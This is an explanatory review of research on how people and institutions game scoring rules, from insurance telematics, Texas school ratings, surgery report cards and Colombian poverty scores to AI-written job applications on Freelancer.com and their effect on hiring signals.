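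Simulations like this can show what would happen if people asked a language model for advice, as many now do, and followed it. They can also show which theoretical predictions depend on everyone finding the exact optimum. But a language model doesn't give up any evenings or savings when it recommends a course, so we can't learn from its answers how much effort a person would be willing to make. We also can't learn whether the effort would make that person better qualified, because the researchers calculate that from a formula. And the results may not apply to newer models, which are much better at this kind of calculation than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were.

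People find it hard to predict how others will respond. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online workers but also some specialists, how much Kenyan phone users would change various behaviours for a given reward. The costs of changing behaviour implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses still did considerably better than a standard one for one of the two traits tested, and almost the same for the other. Rough predictions may help an evaluator identify the features that are easiest to game, but they are a poor basis for estimating what people would spend.

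### If responses are not exact

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that some of the standard model's main conclusions depend on the assumption of exact best responses.

One consequence is an implausible pattern in the data. In the earlier loan example with a cut-off of 50, everyone who starts between 30 and 50 climbs to exactly 50. That would leave nobody between 30 and 50, and a fifth of the population exactly at the cut-off. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt point out that real data often lack such sharp breaks. Some people don't respond, some fall short and others go further than they need to.

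A second problem arises when evaluators keep refitting their rule. In the example with marks, applicants with 50 or more are qualified, and each can gain up to two marks. If everyone responds exactly, a cut-off of 52 is stable, because applicants with 50 or 51 raise their marks to 52. Nobody is left at 50 or 51, so the evaluator has no reason in the new data to change the cut-off.

Now suppose that one applicant in ten never responds. Some qualified applicants will stay at 50 and 51, so the evaluator will see that it is rejecting qualified people and lower the cut-off to 50. Most of the unqualified applicants with 48 and 49 will then climb to 50 and outnumber the qualified people there, so the evaluator will raise the cut-off to 51. But a few qualified applicants will still be at 50, so the evaluator will lower it again, and no cut-off is stable. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt prove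 that no stable rule of this kind exists if any share of the population, however small, does not respond strategically.

The assumption also affects how strict the evaluator should be. Among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming exact best responses leads the evaluator to choose the rule with the highest social burden. Gaming is then as widespread as it can be without people putting in more than acceptance is worth to them, and an evaluator that expects this will raise its cut-off as far as possible to counter it.

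In the loan example, the more accurate cut-off depends on how many people respond. If effort changes only the score and everyone responds exactly, a cut-off of 70 produces no mistakes, while a cut-off of 50 leads to 20 bad loans per hundred people. If only 40% of people respond, the cut-off of 50 leads to 8 bad loans per hundred, while the cut-off of 70 wrongly rejects 12 people per hundred, because most of the qualified people who start between 50 and 70 don't climb. The lower cut-off is then more accurate, and it also reduces the social burden from 0.2 to zero. When fewer than half of people respond, the conflict between accuracy and burden that Milli and colleagues describe does not arise between these two cut-offs.

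Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt propose a model of "noisy response", in which people respond to a slightly distorted version of the rule. This smooths out the breaks in the data, makes stable rules possible again and leads the evaluator to choose a rule with a lower social burden. Björkegren and colleagues took a related approach to the adjusted rules in Kenya. Their model assumed that people respond to incentives but allowed for large, unexplained differences in how easily they do so. Without these differences, the model was no better than one in which nobody responds at predicting which disclosed rules would do well.

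Even with these differences included, the Kenyan model overestimated how much gaming would damage the standard rules. It predicted an error of $7.78 under disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. It was still useful for choosing between rules because it correctly identified the ones people would find easiest to game. An evaluator can use such a model to decide which features deserve less weight, but using it to decide how far to raise a cut-off could lead them to turn away qualified people to prevent gaming that would not have happened.

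## Scoring systems in use where true quality was measured separately

A higher score reflects improvement only if something the evaluator cares about also improves. To check this, researchers need an outcome that is not part of the score, such as accidents for a driving score or later earnings for a school test. They compare how the score and the outcome change when people have a stronger reason to score well. If both improve, at least some of the effort went into improvement, but if only the score rises, it went into gaming. The outcome can also get worse, because people who concentrate on the score may neglect other things that matter.

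The experiments with Kenyan phone users and American student borrowers could not fully apply this test. The Kenyan researchers recorded people's traits beforehand, and late payments are part of an American credit score.

Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the rule, so the test needs a comparison group that had less reason to try to raise its score. Researchers must measure the outcome for everyone the rule affects, including people the score leaves out.

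### Careful driving under monitoring

A large American car insurer offers new customers an average discount of 4.6% on their first premium if they plug a device into their car for up to six months. The device records how far and how fast they drive, how much they drive at night and how hard they brake. The insurer tells customers that these things affect the price, but not exactly how. A further discount, typically about 7%, depends on the driving score and continues after the customer removes the device.

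Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, used liability claims as a separate measure of true quality. Such claims arise when a driver is at least partly to blame for an accident involving someone else, so they are hard to hide. They compared monitored drivers' claims while the monitoring device was in the car with the same drivers' claims over the following year, then subtracted the change over the same period among unmonitored customers.

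Monitored drivers had about 9 fewer claims per thousand (23%) in the six-month period when they used the device than in a later six-month period. They had the device for an average of only 142 days of the first period. Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full six months would have reduced claims by about 30%.

The study's main weakness is its lack of claims records from before monitoring. The evidence that drivers became more careful while monitored is that their claims rose after monitoring ended. If their claims would have risen then anyway, the estimate is too high. Jin and Vasserman found no difference in trend between monitored and unmonitored drivers in later periods, which makes this less likely. The estimate also covers only volunteers who completed the programme. About a quarter of those who started dropped out, some perhaps because they found they couldn't drive more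 carefully.

The extra care was an improvement while it lasted, because it prevented accidents. But the insurer also used the score to set prices for later years, when drivers no longer took the same care, so some of the good behaviour it recorded was a misleading guide to their later driving. The score still helped predict claims. In the six months after monitoring, drivers with the best fifth of scores had about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, while those with the worst fifth had about 40% more.

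Jin and Vasserman estimated the programme's overall value by modelling how customers choose an insurer, a level of cover and whether to accept monitoring. They fitted the model to data from three Midwestern states and simulated the same market without monitoring. The programme raised total surplus, the combined net gain of customers and insurers, by $13.30 per customer per year, or 1.7% of the premium. Customers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while its competitors lost $6.20. Safer driving accounted for 64% of the gain in total surplus.

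The simulation assumes that unmonitored customers pay the same whether or not the insurer offers monitoring, which was true when the insurer introduced the programme. If the insurer later charged those customers more, they would bear some of the cost.

Jin and Vasserman also estimated the cost of monitoring to drivers. Fewer customers accepted monitoring than the financial rewards alone would predict, which implies that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93 to take part. This figure combines the effort of careful driving, the loss of privacy, the inconvenience and any mistaken fears about the programme, which can't be separated using the data. The surplus estimate already allows for these costs.

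A rough calculation suggests that the programme is beneficial partly because people can refuse it. Liability claims cost the insurer an average of $164 per customer every six months, so a 30% reduction would save about $49. Monitoring costs the average customer $93, and the insurer spends another $35 on each monitored driver, so requiring everyone to take part might cost more than it saved. However, this calculation leaves out damage to drivers' own cars, harm that the insurance doesn't cover, and the value of learning who drives safely. Some of the $93 might also disappear if people's fears proved mistaken.

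### Pass rates, degrees and earnings in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas rated its high schools by the share of pupils who passed tenth-grade tests in reading, writing and mathematics, taken at about age 16. Each school's rating depended on its weakest result in any subject for any group of pupils large enough to count. Newspapers published the ratings, and a school in the lowest category, "Low-Performing", faced an evaluation that could lead to dismissals or closure. The schools therefore had a reason to respond to the rule, but their pupils experienced most of the consequences.

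Pass rates rose quickly. In tenth-grade mathematics, they rose from 57% for pupils who started high school in 1994 to 78% for those who started in 2000. This increase alone doesn't show that pupils learned more, because one analysis found that the tests' content became easier between 1995 and 1998.

In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues looked instead at whether pupils went to college and what they earned at 25, using records for 887,713 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999. To isolate the effect of the ratings, they used the state's rising standards. The pass rate a school needed to avoid the lowest rating rose by five percentage points a year, from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000, so a school where about 38% of pupils were likely to pass was safe in 1996 but in danger by 1998. The researchers predicted each school's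 pass rate from its pupils' backgrounds and earlier marks, then compared year groups at the same school that faced different levels of risk.

When a school risked the lowest rating, the benefits went mainly to pupils who had failed a test in eighth grade. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to pass tenth-grade mathematics on time, 1.9 points more likely to attend a four-year college and 1.3 points more likely to complete a degree. They also earned $298 more at age 25. These gains are substantial for a group in which only 10% attended a four-year college and 5% completed a degree.

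The weaker pupils' earnings rose about half as much as their marks would suggest. Deming and colleagues cite earlier research in which young people who scored a tenth of a standard deviation higher on a military aptitude test earned about 2% more as adults. The pupils' mathematics marks rose by about two tenths of a standard deviation, which would predict a 4% increase in earnings. Their actual gain of $298 was about 2% of the group's average earnings.

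Only half of the gain in marks may have had lasting value, but the earnings estimate is too imprecise to be sure, with a margin of error from about 0.4% to 3.8%. In a second analysis, which also used changes in each school's intake, the gains in marks were smaller, and earnings rose by about as much as those gains predicted. Pupils also completed more mathematics courses, including some well beyond the level of the test, which coaching for the test would not explain.

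The results depend on the assumption that year groups at the same school would have done equally well without the pressure. If a school improved for another reason just as it came under threat, the estimated effect of the rating would wrongly include that improvement. Deming and colleagues found that changes in principals, teachers' pay and teachers' experience explained little of the change in risk within a school. Because every school was subject to ratings, the study also can't show whether Texas did better with ratings than it would have without them.

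Pupils gained from this pressure, and schools that improved avoided a damaging label. Some evidence suggests that schools assigned more staff to remedial classes. But the study didn't measure how much extra work teachers and pupils did, so we can't subtract that effort from the gains.

### Changing who counts

The same tests had the opposite effect at schools trying to reach the higher "Recognized" rating, which required a pass rate of 70% in 1995 and 80% from 1998. Marks at these schools did not rise. Pupils who had failed a test in eighth grade became 1.8 percentage points less likely to attend a four-year college and earned $748 (about 5%) less at age 25.

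Schools could raise their pass rate without teaching anyone more by placing weaker pupils in special education. Those pupils could still take the test, but their results didn't count towards the rating. At schools close to the higher rating, the share of weaker pupils newly placed in special education rose by 2.4 percentage points, to more than double the usual 2%. The pupils who were moved no longer had to pass the test to graduate. Weaker pupils at these schools also completed fewer mathematics courses, perhaps because some moved into less demanding classes.

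Schools in danger of the lowest rating would have found this much harder. They had 212 pupils per year group on average, compared with 114 at schools close to the higher rating, and far more of their pupils were failing. To raise its pass rate by five percentage points using exemptions alone, a school with 114 pupils and a 75% pass rate would have to exempt about 7 pupils. A school with 212 pupils and a 45% pass rate would have to exempt about 21, which made better teaching a more realistic option.

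Hospitals and surgeons can also improve their results by changing which patients are counted. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania introduced public report cards on coronary bypass surgery. Surgeons can game a death rate, even though survival is what patients care about, because it covers only patients who have the operation and surgeons can influence who has it.

Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. For 80 of them, the operation carries a 2% risk of death. The other 20 are sicker, with a 10% risk of death if they have the operation and 15% if they don't. If she operates on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average, a death rate of 3.6%. If she turns away the sicker 20 and nobody else operates on them, her death rate falls to 2%, but average deaths among the 100 rise to 4.6. Adjusting the published rate for patients' known illnesses reduces the incentive to turn away sicker patients,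 but a surgeon may notice risks that the adjustment misses.

To detect this kind of selection, researchers have to follow everyone who might need surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) did this with national data on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It found that the report cards led providers to select patients, but also improved the match between patients and hospitals. NBER's summary of the study, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, adds that a larger share of the sicker patients were treated at teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases.

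On balance, treatment used more resources and patients' health got worse, especially among the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards reduced the welfare of patients and society, at least in the short run. Providers could publish better results by avoiding difficult cases. These findings do not cover the effort that surgeons made to improve their results.

Comparing these two states with the rest of the country assumes that their heart patients would otherwise have fared about as well as those elsewhere. The long-run effect could also be better, because surgeons can start turning patients away immediately, while hospitals may need years to improve their surgery or replace staff who perform badly.

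### Changing the record

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households about their housing, utilities, schooling, income and family members. A computer program turned the answers into a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Officials could change a family's score without any change in the family's circumstances.

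The central government explained the formula to municipal officials some time after July 1997. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the scores of about 18 million people. They found that from 1998 onwards, many more people scored at or just below the cut-off than just above it, and that this gap grew over time.

A recession or better targeting of poor neighbourhoods would not explain a sudden break at exactly 47, though either could have lowered scores in general. As a separate measure, Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to answers to similar questions in national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. Nothing depended on these answers, so people had no reason to appear poorer than they were, and their scores showed no break at the cut-off in any of the three years.

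Families probably did not invent false answers on their own, because too many of the answers matched. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom were below the cut-off.

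The break at the cut-off was also larger where elections for mayor were more competitive, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. This fits the idea that local politicians lowered scores to win votes. Families may also have lied, and there are stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. These rough figures depend on how well surveys of 9,000 to 20,000 households represent what the scores would have been without manipulation. The study didn't measure the effort involved, but typing in a false answer takes very little.

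The families whose scores fell gained access to insurance, and politicians probably gained votes. The government paid for the insurance, and poorer families may have received less help as a result. Camacho and Conover nevertheless ask whether the manipulation was harmful overall. In 1993, people with a score of exactly 47 lived on an average of about $49 a month, adjusted for local prices, so families slightly above the cut-off were not rich. If the new recipients badly needed insurance, the false scores may have made up for a cut-off that was too strict. If they were chosen for their political connections, the money was probably less well spent. We can't tell from the records whether the manipulation was harmful overall, because the false answers hide how poor these families were.

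### Causes of the outcome and ways to fake the score

The table compares how each scored feature relates to the outcome and what seems to have been the easiest way to get a better score.

| Scoring system | How the scored feature relates to the outcome | Easiest way to get a better score | What happened outside the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance monitoring | Speed and hard braking can cause accidents | Drive more carefully or less often | About 30% fewer claims during monitoring |
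| Texas schools avoiding the lowest rating | Marks are a result of learning | Teach many weaker pupils more | More degrees and higher earnings among weaker pupils |
| Texas schools seeking a higher rating | Marks are a result of learning | Exempt a few weaker pupils | Fewer degrees and lower earnings among weaker pupils |
| Surgery report cards | Survival is the outcome itself, but only for patients who have surgery | Avoid sicker patients | Worse health, especially among sicker patients |
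| Colombian poverty scores | Answers describe a family's poverty | Enter false answers | No matching change in household surveys |

The Texas results support Miller and colleagues' point that a scoring rule can encourage improvement without rewarding a cause of the outcome, since schools that needed many more pupils to pass had to teach them something. The surgery report cards show that scoring the outcome itself doesn't prevent gaming if providers can choose which patients' outcomes count.

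The ease of faking a good score explains these results better. Both groups of Texas schools faced the same tests in the same years, but those that could reach their target with a few exemptions harmed their weaker pupils, while those that couldn't helped theirs. The comparison is imperfect because the schools seeking a higher rating were also smaller and had fewer poor pupils. But it fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a rule can encourage useful effort only if people can't get the same score with less effort another way.

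Monitored drivers had few easy ways to raise their scores without driving better, because the device recorded what the car did. Some customers plugged it in for the required time without driving, which gave them the best possible score. Jin and Vasserman left these customers out of their analysis. A driver with access to a second car could exploit this, but most people need to drive the car they have insured.

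Texas later limited the use of special education exemptions and began to count improvement in pupils' marks. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. Each remedy suited the purpose of the score. Texas wanted schools to respond by teaching more, so it had reason to keep the rule public and remove the easy alternatives. A poverty score is meant only to identify people who need help, and a family can honestly lower its score only by becoming poorer, so Colombia lost no useful effort by hiding the formula. Secrecy would have been less suitable for the driving score, because drivers who didn't know that hard braking counted would have had less reason to brake gently.

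## Job applications after AI made writing cheap

Freelancers used to have to read a job post and write the letter themselves if they wanted to tailor it to the job. AI tools can now do this in seconds, which allows a close test of the claim that strategic effort is wasted. Careful driving and better teaching changed outcomes directly, but writing a letter about one programming job hardly makes anyone a better programmer. If the effort was pure waste, removing it should save applicants time and leave employers no worse at choosing whom to hire. If hiring gets worse, employers must have been learning something from the effort.

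Employers rarely publish a rule for scoring cover letters, but applicants can guess that a letter tailored to the job will do better than a generic one.

### The value of a tailored application

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short-term digital work. Each application consists of a short written proposal and a bid, the price the worker wants for the job.

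Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details and understood the task, and these counted double. A proposal that was almost a copy of another by the same worker got zero on all five. The other four were more general, such as grammar and relevant experience. The researchers measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her application, which averaged about a minute and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

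In that period, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting her bid by about $26. The average bid was $149.

Employers had good reason to value tailoring. When the same worker spent longer on an application, her proposal was usually more tailored. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent longer applying were more likely to finish it with a five-star review. Galdin and Silbert conclude that tailoring worked like education in Spence's model, because better workers found the effort easier. Their model leaves out the possibility that reading the job post carefully also helped people do the work, which would make some of the effort useful in itself.

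In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on an application while using the tool tended to get lower scores. By spring 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was worth only about $15 to employers, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job with five stars. The time a worker spent applying still predicted this, but employers can't see how long that was.

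### A simulated market without written signals

To estimate how this loss of information affects a market, Galdin and Silbert modeled hiring on the site as it worked before ChatGPT. In the model, workers differ in ability and in the lowest price they would accept for a job, and their proposals signal their ability. The researchers fitted the model to workers' bids, the time workers spent on proposals, and employers' choices.

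They then simulated the same market as if writing took no effort for anyone. Since any worker can send a perfectly tailored proposal, employers learn nothing from it and have to rely on bids, reputation and other visible traits.

| | Change from the market with costly writing |
|---|---|
| How often employers hire workers in the top fifth for ability | 19% less |
| How often employers hire workers in the bottom fifth | 14% more |
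| Average winning bid | 5% lower |
| Workers' surplus | 4% lower |
| Employers' surplus | Less than 1% higher |
| Total surplus | 1% lower |

These figures already include what workers save by not having to write, and the total still fell. If their effort had been pure waste, the total would have risen by the amount they saved.

Part of the workers' loss is a transfer to employers, who save on pay. The loss to the market as a whole comes from hiring the wrong people. Suppose an able worker would do work worth $180 and needs at least $100 to take the job, while a less able one would do work worth $130 and needs at least $80. Hiring the able worker creates a gain of $80, and hiring the less able one a gain of $50. An employer who can't tell them apart will tend to take the lower bid, which will probably come from the less able worker. If the able worker needed only $70, she would usually win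 on price, even without a letter.

Galdin and Silbert find that abler workers tend to need somewhat more pay (a correlation of 0.19). Workers in the top fifth for both ability and the pay they need lose most when writing takes no effort, with employers hiring them 24% less often. Reputation and other visible traits can't make up for the information lost from proposals, because they explain only about 3% of the variation in the kind of ability that proposals revealed.

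The size of these effects depends on the model. The researchers don't observe ability directly, so they infer it from the effort workers made, using an assumed formula for how burdensome that effort was. The simulation also keeps the number of applications at its old level, but the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and employers had to sort through the extra ones.

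Applications also took very little time to write to begin with. Workers spent a minute and a half on each one, so the 29 applications for each job took about 43 minutes in total. If every letter had taken an hour, the total would have been 29 hours, and saving that time could easily have been worth more than better hiring. The result is therefore good evidence that some strategic effort is worthwhile, but we can conclude little from it about signals that take as much time and money as a degree or a year of coaching.

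### The rollout of the writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied what happened when Freelancer.com launched its writing tool. The company had not announced the tool beforehand, and only workers on certain paid plans could use it. Employers couldn't see who had access or which letters the tool had written. The researchers examined 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after. They measured tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a letter matched those in the job post.

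Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on letters by comparing changes among workers who had access with changes among those who didn't. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool's launch, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-4's effect on the two groups had settled by then. On this assumption, using the tool made a letter 1.3 standard deviations more tailored. Access helped most when a worker's earlier letters had been generic, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Access may also have raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5%, but that estimate is fragile.

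Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%. Before the launch, roughly 7% of applications led to a callback, and the rate was about 0.5 percentage points higher for letters that were one standard deviation more tailored. Afterwards the difference was about 0.24 points. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger, but reputation did not become noticeably more important for offers.

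Unlike the effect on letters, these market-wide changes come from a simple before-and-after comparison, so the spread of ChatGPT may explain part of them. The timing still suggests that the tool mattered, because the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened in the first month after its launch. The link weakened by about half among employers who had recently hired on the site and by 28% among the rest, perhaps because experienced employers noticed sooner that the letters had changed.

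The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters written without the tool, by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of these applicants may have used ChatGPT instead. But those who still wrote their own letters got less for the same effort than before, because employers couldn't be sure they had written the letters themselves.

Cui and colleagues found no detectable change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project. Workers' bids and the wages employers paid also stayed about the same.

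### Why the two findings are compatible

The simulated harm is mainly a change in who gets hired, and Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of those hired. An employer who chooses a worse programmer still fills the job. In the simulation, the share of posted jobs that end in a hire falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%, which would be hard to see in weekly figures. The steady rate of finished projects is some evidence against a large drop in quality, but the work in those projects could still be poor.

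The simulation also removes all the information in proposals at once. In the months after the real launch, workers used the tool for only 17% of letters, and the link between tailoring and callbacks remained about half as strong as before.

The wage findings are harder to reconcile, since a 5% fall in winning bids should be visible. But the fall may take longer than five months to appear, because it would begin only after able workers found that they could no longer stand out and started to compete on price. In Galdin and Silbert's records, which run to July 2024, the average winning bid was about 5% lower after ChatGPT than before. However, the number of applications per job had more than doubled, which alone could have lowered bids.

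Cui and colleagues suggest that hiring held up because reputation partly replaced letters as a source of information. This could be true even if Galdin and Silbert are right that employers can learn little from visible traits about the ability that proposals revealed, because reputation may reflect other things employers care about, such as reliability. If it reflects them well enough, employers have lost less than the tailoring figures suggest. Otherwise, they have replaced a useful signal with a weak one and are getting worse work. Researchers would need to assess the work itself to find out which is true.

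### When help hides skill and when it reveals it

An earlier kind of writing help had better results. In 2021, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton gave randomly chosen job seekers on an online labour platform access to software that corrected errors and suggested changes to text they had written themselves (*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, 2023). According to Cui and colleagues' summary, the help improved workers' employment outcomes without making employers less satisfied.

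Employers weren't disappointed by workers whose spelling the software had corrected, as they should have been if good spelling had been a sign of ability. The errors had probably made it harder to see what these workers could do. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, who discuss the experiment in *Labor Market Signals* (2026), point out that English was not the first language of most of the job seekers. Their résumés were also only about 70 words long and focused on professional experience. For these job seekers, the effort of avoiding mistakes looks like waste, and removing it helped. However, some of their gains may have come at the expense of applicants without the software.

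A model by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, helps explain why writing assistance can have such different effects. The quality of an application is

$$s=a+e_n+e_g+\varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is effort, $e_n$ is expertise, $e_g$ is the boost from AI and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The employer sees only the total, $s$. In equilibrium everyone makes the same effort, so the employer can allow for it. But the boost varies, much as gaming ability does in Frankel and Kartik's model, and its effect on hiring depends on who gets the most from it.

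Let $\sigma_n^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variances of expertise, boost and chance, and let $\sigma_{ng}$ be the covariance of expertise and boost, which is positive if experts gain more. The share of the variation in expertise that the employer can infer from applications is then

$$\rho^2=\frac{(\sigma_n^2+\sigma_{ng})^2}{\sigma_n^2\,(\sigma_n^2+\sigma_g^2+2\sigma_{ng}+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}.$$

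Suppose all three variances are 1. Without AI, the employer can infer half the variation in expertise. If AI's boost is unrelated to expertise, the share falls to a third. It falls to an eighth if novices gain more, with a covariance of −0.5 between boost and expertise, but rises to 56% if experts gain more, with a covariance of 0.5.

Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or start-up pitches. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience in hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. The judges knew which texts ChatGPT had helped with.

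ChatGPT helped novices slightly more than experts, and it increased evaluators' errors by 4–9%. That estimate comes from measures of proportional change, and the average squared error hardly changed. Evaluators also said they would pay 6–9% more for further evidence, such as a background check. Some of the burden of showing who is qualified may therefore shift from applicants to employers instead of disappearing.

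Among writers from countries where English is not a main language, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did. ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate about these writers on one measure, but on another its effect was not clearly different from its effect for other writers. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts know enough of their field's English vocabulary to guide the tool, while novices don't.

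### Applicants for a first job

Freelancers can point to past reviews, but people looking for their first job have less to show. Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know about the two groups, rated letters from students with access about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and weaker applicants gained the most.

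Access to ChatGPT did not improve students' chances of getting an interview. It helped with standard parts of the letter, such as the introduction, but recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. Students repeatedly asked it to help explain their motivation, with little success. It removed many language mistakes but also used longer words, so recruiters found the letters no clearer.

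In a second experiment, 401 recruiters assessed some of the same letters. They could not tell better than chance which students had used ChatGPT. When the researchers told the recruiters who had used it, they rated the best letters written without ChatGPT more highly and were more likely to invite the students who wrote them to an interview. Disclosure could protect applicants who write well themselves, but it would give others a reason to hide their use of AI.

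Using a model based on these results, Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate that such tools reduce the efficiency of matching people to jobs by up to 0.8%. As in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the loss is small. Both experiments with ChatGPT used versions from 2023 or early 2024, which were much weaker than current models. Newer tools may write a more convincing account of someone's motivation, and how much experts gain relative to novices may have changed.

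### Whose gains count

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, able workers no longer put any effort into writing applications, but they get fewer jobs. If the only goal is to reduce strategic effort, this is an improvement. It could also count as an improvement under the social burden, which ignores how often qualified people succeed. But the sum of everyone's gains and losses falls slightly, and workers' welfare alone falls by more. Employers as a group have little reason to object, because lower wages make up for worse work.

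The experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton supports removing effort even if workers and employers count equally, at least for the workers who got the software and the employers who hired them. Cowgill and colleagues measured accuracy, which matters most to an employer who wants to select the right people. They did not weigh the larger errors against the time writers saved, so their result alone can't show whether people are better or worse off overall. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that the main short-run effect was to change how gains were divided among workers, which a simple total would not show.

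Newcomers could lose the most from that change. Before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's data had never won a job on the site when they applied. Employers valued a worker with a high reputation about $87 more than a newcomer with the same bid and apparent ability. In the simulation, each group of workers with the same visible traits wins about the same share of jobs as before, so newcomers as a group may not lose many jobs. But an able newcomer can no longer show that she is better than the rest. The model also treats each job separately, so it leaves out the later work she might have won with a good first review.

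Cui and colleagues warn that the shift towards reputation may favour established workers, but they did not measure its effect on newcomers. Their comparison of workers with and without the tool includes only people who were active both before and after the launch, so it excludes everyone who joined later.

In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article by the Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests that employers could hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering her the rest. This would let a newcomer show what she can do without a track record or a convincing letter. The employer would have to pay for the trial and check the work, but the newcomer's effort would get part of the job done, unlike time spent on a letter.
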